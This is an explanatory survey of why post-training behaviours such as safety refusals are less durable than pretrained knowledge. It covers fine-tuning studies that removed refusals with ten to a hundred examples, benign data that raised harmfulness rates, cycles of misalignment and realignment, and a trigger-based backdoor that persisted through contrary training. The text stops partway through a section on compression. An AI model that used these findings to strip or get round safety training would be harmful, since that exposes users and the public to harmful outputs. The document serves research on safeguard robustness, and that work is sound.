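# Explanations for why post-training is less durable than pretraining

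## What the asymmetry is and how durability is measured

What a language model learns in the late stages of training is usually easier to undo than what it learns in the first stage. A chat assistant that refuses dangerous requests can lose much of that habit after a little further training, sometimes even on harmless data, while its grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge stay almost unchanged. This matters to AI safety because developers install most of what makes a model safe to talk to (refusals, honesty, a steady character) in the late stages, and anyone who has the model's parameters or pays for a fine-tuning service can train it further. Comparing the several explanations researchers have proposed requires an agreed definition of "less durable" and a clear list of the observations to explain.

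### The stages of training

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, it practises this on a very large body of text, trillions of tokens in current models. The measure of error is the next-token loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T it is

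L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and p for the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A token of which the model was certain adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave a chance of one in a thousand adds about 6.9.

Training lowers this number by gradient steps. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, works out for each parameter which way a small change would lower it, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction:

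θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η controls how far the parameters move. Optimizers used in practice rescale the gradient ∇L before applying it, but the principle is the same. The loss here covers only the current batch, so what the model learned from earlier batches survives only if the new step happens to preserve or reinforce it.

Many developers follow pretraining with midtraining, a late stage of training on selected data with a refreshed learning rate. The resulting base model only continues text. Given an exam question, it may answer and then write the next question on the exam.

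Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and it comes in a few main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and apply the next-token loss to the responses alone. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in two moves: developers fit a separate reward model to people's judgments, then train the language model to score well under it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, it minimizes

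− log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to answer y, π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a scale factor. The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases relative to the same ratio in the frozen copy. Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers train "reasoning" models largely in this way, or by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions.

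Later fine-tuning here means any training after that. It is benign if its data are harmless and unrelated to safety, as when a company adapts a chat model to its own documents, and adversarial if the aim is to undo a behavior. Much of the research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to add to them, because this uses far fewer computing resources than updating every parameter.

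### Durability as a procedure

The durability of a behavior is the amount of later training it takes to change it. To measure it, researchers can choose a score for the behavior, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and score the model. They then train the model further on stated data with a stated learning rate and batch size, saving and scoring copies along the way. Finally, they report how many steps or tokens it took for the score to move by an amount fixed in advance, such as halfway back to the base model's score. One behavior is more durable than another, under that particular later training, if it takes more steps to change.

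Few papers follow this full procedure. Most fix the amount of training and report how far the score moved. That gives only one point on the curve, so it can't distinguish a fast early drop that levels off from a slow, steady decline. Rebound, a fast early loss that is said to grow with the distance post-training had moved the model, is a claim about the shape of that curve. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) come closer in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They train a model on three tasks in a row and measure its compliance with harmful requests at the start and after each task.

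A score on its own also lacks a zero point. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) supplies one with a quantity it names safety persistence. Write S for safety training, H for helpfulness training, and "S,H" for the one followed by the other. The definition then amounts to

persistence = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

A value of 0 means that the helpfulness training erased the earlier safety training, and a value of 1 means that it left the safety training intact. The comparison with a model trained only for helpfulness matters because later fine-tuning also changes scores for reasons unrelated to undoing the safety training.

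*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests several training methods meant to stop a model from following cues in its prompt. After 125 steps of benign fine-tuning, the unwanted behavior rose again under every method, and on Google's Gemma the methods appeared to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model, which had not been trained with any of these methods, drifted in the same direction. Once the researchers subtracted that drift, no Gemma method showed a loss distinguishable from noise. On Meta's Llama, one method still showed some relapse, though the interval included zero. When the researchers used log-odds instead of plain rates, the unwanted behavior rose more under a different method, so the ranking of methods by durability can depend on the scale of the score.

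Surface features of the data can be just as misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model in cycles on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The risky advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo this, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

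Durability measurements have been least reliable in research on defenses against adversarial fine-tuning. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined several published defenses and warned that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the original conclusions about two of the defenses did not hold when testers repeated the attack with different random seeds, or changed the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data. Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred, according to a comparison cited in *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for resistance to such attacks. A durability figure therefore depends on the fine-tuning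 setup as much as on the model, and figures from different papers should not be compared directly.

### Three claims that often run together

"Pretraining sticks and post-training washes off" combines three claims. The first is that knowledge from pretraining survives post-training, so the assistant can still do what the base model could. The second is that dispositions absorbed from pretraining text, such as values or attitudes, also survive post-training. The third is that later fine-tuning overrides behavior added in post-training. Each could be true without the others. For instance, a model might keep all its facts but lose its attitudes, or post-training might be fragile even if nothing from pretraining is especially durable.

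The claim about dispositions has the least evidence of the three, and most of it comes from experiments that vary when the material enters training. In one of these, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), values trained in from the start of pretraining weakened under later training on chemistry texts but remained stronger than values trained in by other methods. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) fell for every method.

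### How much knowledge survives post-training

For decades, researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, have expected new training to destroy what a network learned earlier. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) tests whether this happens in the post-training that developers use in practice. It compares nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training, on 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains.

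Their method avoids averages. If a model forgets one president and learns another, its average score stays level while a fact has gone missing. So they count, question by question, the answers that were right before training and wrong after it (forgetting), and separately those that went from wrong to right (backward transfer). Guessing complicates this on multiple-choice tests. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would show 25% "forgetting" between them, since a right answer followed by a wrong one comes up a quarter of the time. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options, which makes the expected share of accidental losses

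F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

with a_pre and a_post the accuracies before and after. They subtract this from the raw count, and call the remainder low if it is under 10% of questions, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above that.

Instruction tuning, the ordinary supervised and preference training that produces a chat model, caused low to moderate forgetting in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Training base models on reasoning had similar effects, but the gains in mathematics and logic were larger, and high losses were mainly confined to culture. Light reasoning training of existing chat models caused little forgetting or improvement. Larger models mostly forgot less. By contrast, the same paper rates the losses as high in most of the earlier studies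 it lists on forgetting in language models. One of those studies found a drop of around 10% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects.

A moderate result still means that between 10% and 20% of questions flipped from right to wrong. There were also clear exceptions. A mathematics model from the Qwen family forgot across many categories, and a group of models trained narrowly on code reasoning showed consistently high forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues looked at individual answers, they often found that a model had ignored the requested format, replying with a number where the test wanted a letter or burying the answer in program code. They therefore caution that their measure can register a failure to bring knowledge out as well as a loss of it. This supports the claim that knowledge survives, since some of the recorded losses are probably not losses of knowledge. The results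 also suggest that knowledge survives partly because of what developers choose to train on. Models with a broad mix of training data tended to forget less, although no single factor explained the results of the heavier reasoning training.

### How easily post-trained behavior gives way

The standard reference for the fragility of post-training is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both long superseded, a little further training. To score safety, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating.

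Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%. Fine-tuning on just ten, for under 20 cents, was enough to make it answer nearly any harmful instruction. The researchers estimated that the safety tuning this undid had used thousands or millions of data points.

The more surprising part concerned harmless data. The researchers ran one pass over public instruction-following datasets that contain ordinary requests and helpful replies:

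| Model | Later fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Benign fine-tuning weakened refusals but did not eliminate them, and all five rates rose but stayed far below the level that harmful data produced. The effect varied by type of request, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. The researchers report that the fine-tuned models remained capable on ordinary tasks.

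Studies of newer models have found similar results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, summarization in German and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each, in all six possible orders. Without countermeasures, both models ended up more likely to comply with harmful requests than before, and much of the variation between orders depended on which task came last. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example showed good behavior on its own. The rate of misaligned answers still rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality questions, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy questions. Those examples taught behavior that was appropriate in one context but wrong in the one tested, so this is weaker evidence about unrelated data than the older result, but it does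 show that checking each example for harm doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned.

*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) removed refusals from ten different models by training on just ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, the smallest harmless dataset on record. Because the training was designed to break refusals, it counts as adversarial despite its harmless content. The result shows how little training can be enough, but not what an ordinary customer's data would do.

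*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether post-trained safety is as easy to restore as it is to remove. The study used six fine-tuning methods to make four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral) unsafe, then tried to restore safety in two of them. Each model answered 1,900 unsafe questions, and three other models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. With the most data-efficient method, 13 examples were enough to misalign every model except Gemma 2, which only one of the six methods misaligned. Realignment used sets of 500 and 950 examples and partly restored safety. DPO restored safety best, but somewhat reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. Over five rounds of misaligning and realigning the same model, both kinds of training became slightly less effective each round.

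The 13 examples used to break safety and the 950 used to restore it are not directly comparable, because the researchers varied the size of the harmful dataset, from 13 examples to 390, to see how few would be enough, but kept the restoring datasets at fixed sizes. The harmful data also gave a sharper and more repetitive signal, since it paired explicit unsafe answers with stock refusals, while the restoring data compared varied answers of which one was merely more benign than the other. The study established that safety came back incompletely under the tested conditions and that Gemma 2 was much tougher than its peers. The researchers could not trace the reasons for Gemma 2's toughness because the developers have not published their training data.

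Zhang and colleagues also scored every misaligned model on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average score was 74.7 out of 100 before misalignment and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method. The lower scores were partly due to models following instructions less well. Under the method that damaged safety most, Llama 3.1's score on MMLU fell from 67.4 to 67.2, and its score on grade-school mathematics did not change. Here the asymmetry appears within single training runs, since the same gradient steps that removed the refusals left pretrained knowledge almost unchanged.

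### Why the usual comparison is unfair

Those steps, though, trained the model directly against refusing, using harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The experiment included no comparable training to make the model get arithmetic wrong. This is typical of the literature, where later training often targets post-trained behavior and seldom targets pretrained behavior, which naturally makes post-trained behavior look less durable. When training does oppose a habit from pretraining, the habit can weaken quickly. For example, base models keep generating text past the end of an answer, and Harmon and colleagues had to set explicit stopping points when they tested them. Instruction tuning suppresses this tendency well enough for people to hold conversations with the resulting model.

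Part of this objection doesn't apply to benign fine-tuning, which weakens refusals even though its data don't target them. But the two stages of learning still differ in several ways at once, and any of these might explain the difference in durability.

Pretraining uses far more tokens than post-training, and it comes first. Any pretrained knowledge still present at test time has therefore survived the rest of pretraining, midtraining and post-training, and whatever was easy to dislodge is already gone. A refusal learned in the last week of post-training hasn't been through that selection. The objectives also differ. Pretraining scores the model on every token of its text, supervised fine-tuning scores it only on the response, and DPO scores only how likely the model makes one answer relative to another.

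Learning rates vary between stages and laboratories, and they directly affect the outcome. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama-2 from the recommended 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 128 to between 16 and 64, harmfulness generally rose further. More passes over the same data did not reliably increase it, possibly because an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful questions. Training data also exercises some abilities more broadly than others. Almost any English text gives practice in grammar and common knowledge, while a dataset of recipes or customer queries gives no practice in refusing requests.

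Losses are also easier to see in refusal scores than in knowledge scores. A refusal benchmark measures one behavior, and its score starts near the maximum, so it has little room to rise. A knowledge benchmark averages over thousands of separate facts, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others, and only a question-by-question comparison shows the losses.

The evidence above shows that post-trained behavior is often fragile and pretrained knowledge mostly is not, but it does not show that the stage of training is the reason. A fair test would teach the same material, in the same quantity, to one model early in training and to another late, then put both through identical further training. Some experiments approach this design.

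### What an explanation has to cover

Some behaviors installed after pretraining last, so an explanation of the asymmetry should not imply that everything learned late is lost. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that safety training largely survived later training for helpfulness, and Gemma 2 resisted five of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on it. Backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, can also persist alongside contrary training. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples that contained a trigger, mixed with an equal number of ordinary refusals. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger.

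Researchers have proposed five explanations. The simplest is that post-training accounts for so small a share of a model's data and computation that a modest amount of later training can outweigh it. According to the theory of elasticity, a language model behaves like a compressed version of all its training data, and further training worsens its fit to the small post-training dataset before its fit to the huge pretraining one, which moves the model back toward its pretrained state. A geometric account holds that pretrained abilities lie in a wide basin of the parameter space, where small changes do no harm, while post-trained behavior lies in a narrower or steeper region. A fourth explanation is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what the new data don't exercise, and most new data exercise language and knowledge but not refusals. The fifth is that post-training changes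 the model too little. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), for example, attributes the weakness to formulaic refusals, which tie many different harmful prompts to one narrow kind of response that a model can easily learn and lose.

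## The small amount of data and compute in post-training

The simplest explanation for why post-training is less durable than pretraining is that post-training uses a tiny share of the tokens and compute that go into a model, so it changes the model only a little, and small changes are easy to reverse. On this account, a fine-tuning run that wipes out refusals should leave intact the knowledge built up over trillions of tokens. Post-training's share is tiny in well-documented open models, at least until 2025. The two inferences, that a small share produces a small change and that a small change is easy to reverse, are much weaker.

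### The shares in documented models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and published the size of each stage. Pretraining took 500 billion tokens and midtraining another 50 billion. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations plus some multiple-choice questions, all seen twice, for about 4 billion tokens. Its data share is therefore

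4 / (500 + 50 + 4) ≈ 0.7%

Only 150,000 of the conversations concerned safety. If they were of average length, safety examples made up about 0.05% of the tokens. A round of DPO followed on 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of which concerned safety.

Post-training's share of compute can be even smaller. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, about 0.2% of the total.

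But later fine-tuning usually uses even less data and compute than post-training. Qi and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If training had a weak effect because it was a small share of the total, those ten examples should have had the weakest effect of all. The argument from quantity also has to explain why the most recent training has more effect than its share would predict.

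### Gradient descent keeps no tally

That premise comes from how training works. A gradient step depends on the current weights, batch, and optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. With the default settings in PyTorch, a common software library, these averages reach back roughly 10 and 1,000 steps, respectively. Nothing records that the model has seen fifty thousand batches of one kind and five hundred of another. If two models have the same weights and optimizer state, the next batch will change them in the same way, whatever their histories.

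A model with a single weight w makes the consequence plain. Suppose task A has the loss ½h(w − a)² and task B the loss ½h(w − b)², so that A pulls the weight toward a, B pulls it toward b, and h sets how steep both losses are. Each step at learning rate η shrinks the distance to the current target by the factor 1 − ηh. After complete training on A and then n steps on B, the weight stands at

w = b + (1 − ηh)ⁿ (a − b)

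With ηh = 0.01, it takes 69 steps on B to cover half the distance and 500 to cover over 99% of it. The formula doesn't include the number of steps spent on A, so once the weight has reached a, even a million more steps on A would not protect it from training on B.

The same formula applies in reverse, so A would overwrite B exactly as fast as B overwrote A. The toy model explains why late training can override a much larger amount of early training, but not why early learning would be more durable. Any asymmetry must come from factors the model omits, such as tasks that use different weights, losses of different steepness, or later data that keep rehearsing only one task. The theory of elasticity takes a different approach, with a theorem that treats the share of data as a formal quantity.

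Real pretraining never fully converges, so more of it keeps changing the model. The amount of training could affect durability by moving the weights further, changing more of them, supplying more information, or repeating a lesson in many settings. Repetition is the hardest of these to isolate. Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 of their 4,174 test scenarios, in forms from news articles to film plots, and the resulting dispositions partly survived post-training. A fine-tuning set seen twice has far less variety. However, most of the effect appeared when the researchers inserted documents only in midtraining, which counts against the idea that the lesson had to recur throughout pretraining.

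### How far the weights move

If amount works through distance, post-training should move the weights only slightly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measures this on released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The measure is the size of the change relative to the size of the weights:

ε = ‖W_instruct − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The average was 0.006 for Mistral v0.3, 0.045 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.110 and 0.156 for the Llama 3.2 models. Post-training touched almost everything. Of the 339 separate arrays of weights in Qwen2.5-7B, only two small ones came through byte for byte identical, and in Llama 3.1 8B none of the 291 did.

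The change is small in most cases, but it varies about 25-fold between models, even though post-training is a tiny share of total training for all of them. The paper links larger changes to heavier use of RLHF. Model size is also a factor, since Qwen models under a billion parameters changed three to four times as much as those with three billion or more. Comparing finished models can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of size.

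There is also little evidence that a larger change during post-training makes a behavior more durable. The relative change was about ten times smaller in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 1, yet Zhang and colleagues found Gemma 2 very hard to misalign. A proper test would apply the same attack to both generations.

How far fine-tuning moves a model seems to depend more directly on the learning rate than on fine-tuning's share of the training data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured this distance in small models that had received different amounts of pretraining. It was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining. A developer can therefore change how far the same dataset moves a model by changing the learning rate.

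Calling these changes small is also questionable. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) added random noise to the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled to the same size as the real post-training update. With the noise, the model solved 11.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The instruction-tuned version solved 64.5%, slightly more than the base model's 59.5%, though the base model was tested with a different style of prompt.

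The experiment used one very small model, and post-training moves the weights of such models furthest. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that knowledge survives post-training because the weights hardly move. They moved far enough that a change that large can ruin the model, but the directions they moved in left its knowledge intact. In an earlier comparison, post-training was judged superficial because it barely changed the effective rank of the weight matrices, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses. The real update to Qwen3-0.6B changed effective rank by 0.13%, but that figure doesn't show how much damage an update of the same length can do.

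To undo the small weight change from post-training, later training has to move the weights in the opposite direction. In a model with n parameters, a step in a random direction has only about 1/√n of its length along any chosen line, which is one part in 90,000 for 8 billion parameters. Random drift would therefore ruin the whole model long before it reversed post-training. If benign fine-tuning removes refusals but spares arithmetic, then either its gradients push systematically against refusals, or refusals fail under changes that leave arithmetic intact, and the small size of the original weight change explains neither possibility.

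Distance between outputs looks more promising than distance between weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and finds that one quantity predicts how much of its earlier skills a model loses under either method. The quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after training,

KL = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

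averaged over prompts x from the new task, with π₀ the model before and π the model after. It is zero if the two give every answer the same probability. Reinforcement learning forgot less because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model. When the researchers built a supervised dataset that kept the divergence as low as possible, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as R² = 0.96, meaning that the divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

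That figure probably overstates the strength of the relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) notes that most of the evidence came from synthetic tasks. Across its own language models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for only 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always bring more forgetting. Both studies agree that reinforcement learning changes outputs less and causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and neither study's result relies on a count of training tokens.

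### How many weights change

Post-training could also be fragile because it changes only a small share of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, a term it also applies to DPO and similar preference methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, which the paper counts as unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for over 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

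The researchers then repeated the training from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same model. In the DPO run, 94.0% of the weights matched those of the original run, and all of them matched under a tolerance ten times as wide. But the update matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so the changes were spread across many directions, whereas a LoRA update has low rank by construction.

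Much of this sparsity depends on how computers store the numbers. Most training software runs the model in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. A weight changes in that format only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% had the same bfloat16 value after the step. An Adam step moves a weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in the paper. A weight of 0.01 needs a change of about 0.00004 to register, or some 13 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up.

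In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a tolerance suited to the number format. By this count, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model after unusually long training on mixed tasks. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues don't attribute all of the sparsity to rounding, because five separate runs from the same starting model changed many of the same weights, more than chance would produce. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning in bfloat16.

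The gap between the two methods is well established, but the fraction of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that the sparsity of the weight changes mostly disappears when the weights are stored in a 32-bit format, with no gain in task performance. If durability depended on the number of weights changed, switching to this format should make the learned behavior last longer without otherwise changing it, and there is no reason to expect that.

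### How much information post-training supplies

A more careful version of the argument counts information instead of tokens. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning compute a loss at every token they score. Reinforcement learning often gives a single verdict, right or wrong, on a whole attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay, sets out the reasoning and asks why the method works at all. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

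H(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits when the model already succeeds 99% of the time. Attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates, from rough guesses at GPT-4's size and training data, that the model had about 3 bits of storage capacity for each token it was trained on. If pretraining supplied 3 bits per token and reinforcement learning supplied one bit per attempt of 100,000 tokens, pretraining would supply about 300,000 times as much information per token.

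Experiments with LoRA are consistent with this explanation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* contrasts a terabit of weights with the gigabit or megabit of data in a typical post-training set. Zhu and colleagues cite its finding that in reinforcement learning, training even a rank-1 correction, the smallest LoRA allows, can match training all the weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

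This is the best form of the argument from quantity, because it can account for the ten examples. If the base model can already both refuse and comply, post-training may only have to select between them, and either choice takes few bits to specify. A fine-tuning set far too small to teach a model chemistry could still change whether it refuses or complies.

But the number of bits depends on what kind of thing the model learned, not when it learned it. Base models learn in pretraining to keep writing past the end of an answer, and instruction tuning easily suppresses this habit. A behavior that takes few bits to specify, such as a backdoor, is also not necessarily easy to remove. The backdoor that Qi and colleagues planted took hold despite contrary training at the same time.

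### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

The argument from quantity also implies that the more pretraining a model has had, the better its abilities should withstand later training. Springer and colleagues found cases where the abilities of models with more pretraining withstood it less well.

They took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. The base model had kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, the order changed:

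| Measure after fine-tuning | OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (quality of answers to instructions) | up to 3% lower |
| ARC (school science questions) | about 2% lower |

Overall, the model trained on 3 trillion tokens fell to the level of a copy fine-tuned after only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. Losing whatever it had learned last does not easily explain the drop, because the model should then have fallen back to the level of the 2.3-trillion-token one, and it ended up below that.

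Copies saved at different points in a single run also differ in their learning rate, which could have distorted the comparison. So the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then either added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. In both cases, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more its predictions on ordinary web text deteriorated. Choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model removed the problem on some tasks but not others.

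A simplified mathematical model in the same paper suggests a reason. A two-layer linear network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Let σ be the strength of the next pattern, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the pattern lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, at a cost of about 2dγ²σ. The net change in the loss after noise is at least

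(2dγ² − σ)σ

which is positive once σ drops below 2dγ². From there on, each further pattern makes the undisturbed network better and the disturbed one worse.

The researchers did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and the losses in the 1-billion model were a few percent, much smaller than the collapse of refusals. They also measured damage to pretrained abilities, not the durability of post-trained ones. Still, the study shows that more training on something does not always make it harder to dislodge. Sensitivity to change can grow with training, and in these models it sometimes grew faster than the benefits of the extra data.

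### Post-training's growing share

The claim that post-training uses a negligible amount of computation is now dated. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the model's July 2025 announcement, describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much computation as before. xAI gave no figures for the two stages, so the phrase can't be read as a ratio between them. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the comparison as ten times what xAI had spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 3.

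DeepSeek (2025) reported in December that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was over 10% of the cost of pretraining. A year earlier, the 5,000 hours of post-training for DeepSeek-V3 were 0.19% of the pretraining hours. If the company counted costs in the same way both times, the ratio rose more than fiftyfold.

If the amount of post-training explains its fragility, behavior added to DeepSeek-V3.2 should be much harder to remove than behavior added to DeepSeek-V3, which had less post-training. The disclosures report spending and performance but not resistance to later fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether this is true. Comparing the two finished models would not settle it either, because their data and methods also differ. A cleaner experiment would give copies of one base model different amounts of the same post-training, then count the steps of identical later fine-tuning needed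 to undo it in each copy.

Even a positive result might not extend to refusals. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts, so compute can grow a great deal without a matching increase in what the model learns from. Most of the added compute also goes toward things other than refusals. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work, used them to produce training data for the final model, and then combined reasoning, agent and alignment training in one stage of reinforcement learning. This could make a model's programming skill far more durable without making its refusals any more durable.

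## Compression and elasticity

Gradient descent does not track how much data a model has already been trained on, so a theory that the amount of pretraining protects what it taught needs a mechanism. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on data compression. The paper treats a language model as a way of storing text in as few bits as possible, and argues that disturbing the model damages its fit to a small dataset, such as the post-training data, far more than its fit to a large one, such as the pretraining data. It calls the resulting tendency to move back toward pretrained behavior "elasticity".

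Their account has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution during post-training. Rebound is a post-trained model's tendency to return toward that distribution when later training opposes the post-training, and to return faster the further post-training had moved it.

The formal definition of elasticity is broad. A model that has been aligned on a dataset is elastic if some simple procedure, using far less data, can bring it back to within a fixed distance of its state before alignment. Fine-tuning that removes refusals with ten examples comes close to meeting this definition, so the definition is mostly a name for the observation, and the explanation has to come from the theorem.

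### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

A good compressor gives shorter codes to more common texts. The ideal code for a text of probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a text with a one-in-eight chance takes three bits. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, comes very close to this length if it has a predicted probability for each next token. The code for a whole text is then about as long as the text's total next-token loss, measured in bits. Training that lowers the loss therefore also shortens the code, and the compression rate (the length of the code divided by the length of the original text) can stand in for the loss.

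The same holds for a dataset the model fits badly. If texts occur in the data with probabilities p(x) and the model gives them probabilities q(x), the average code length is the cross-entropy

C = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

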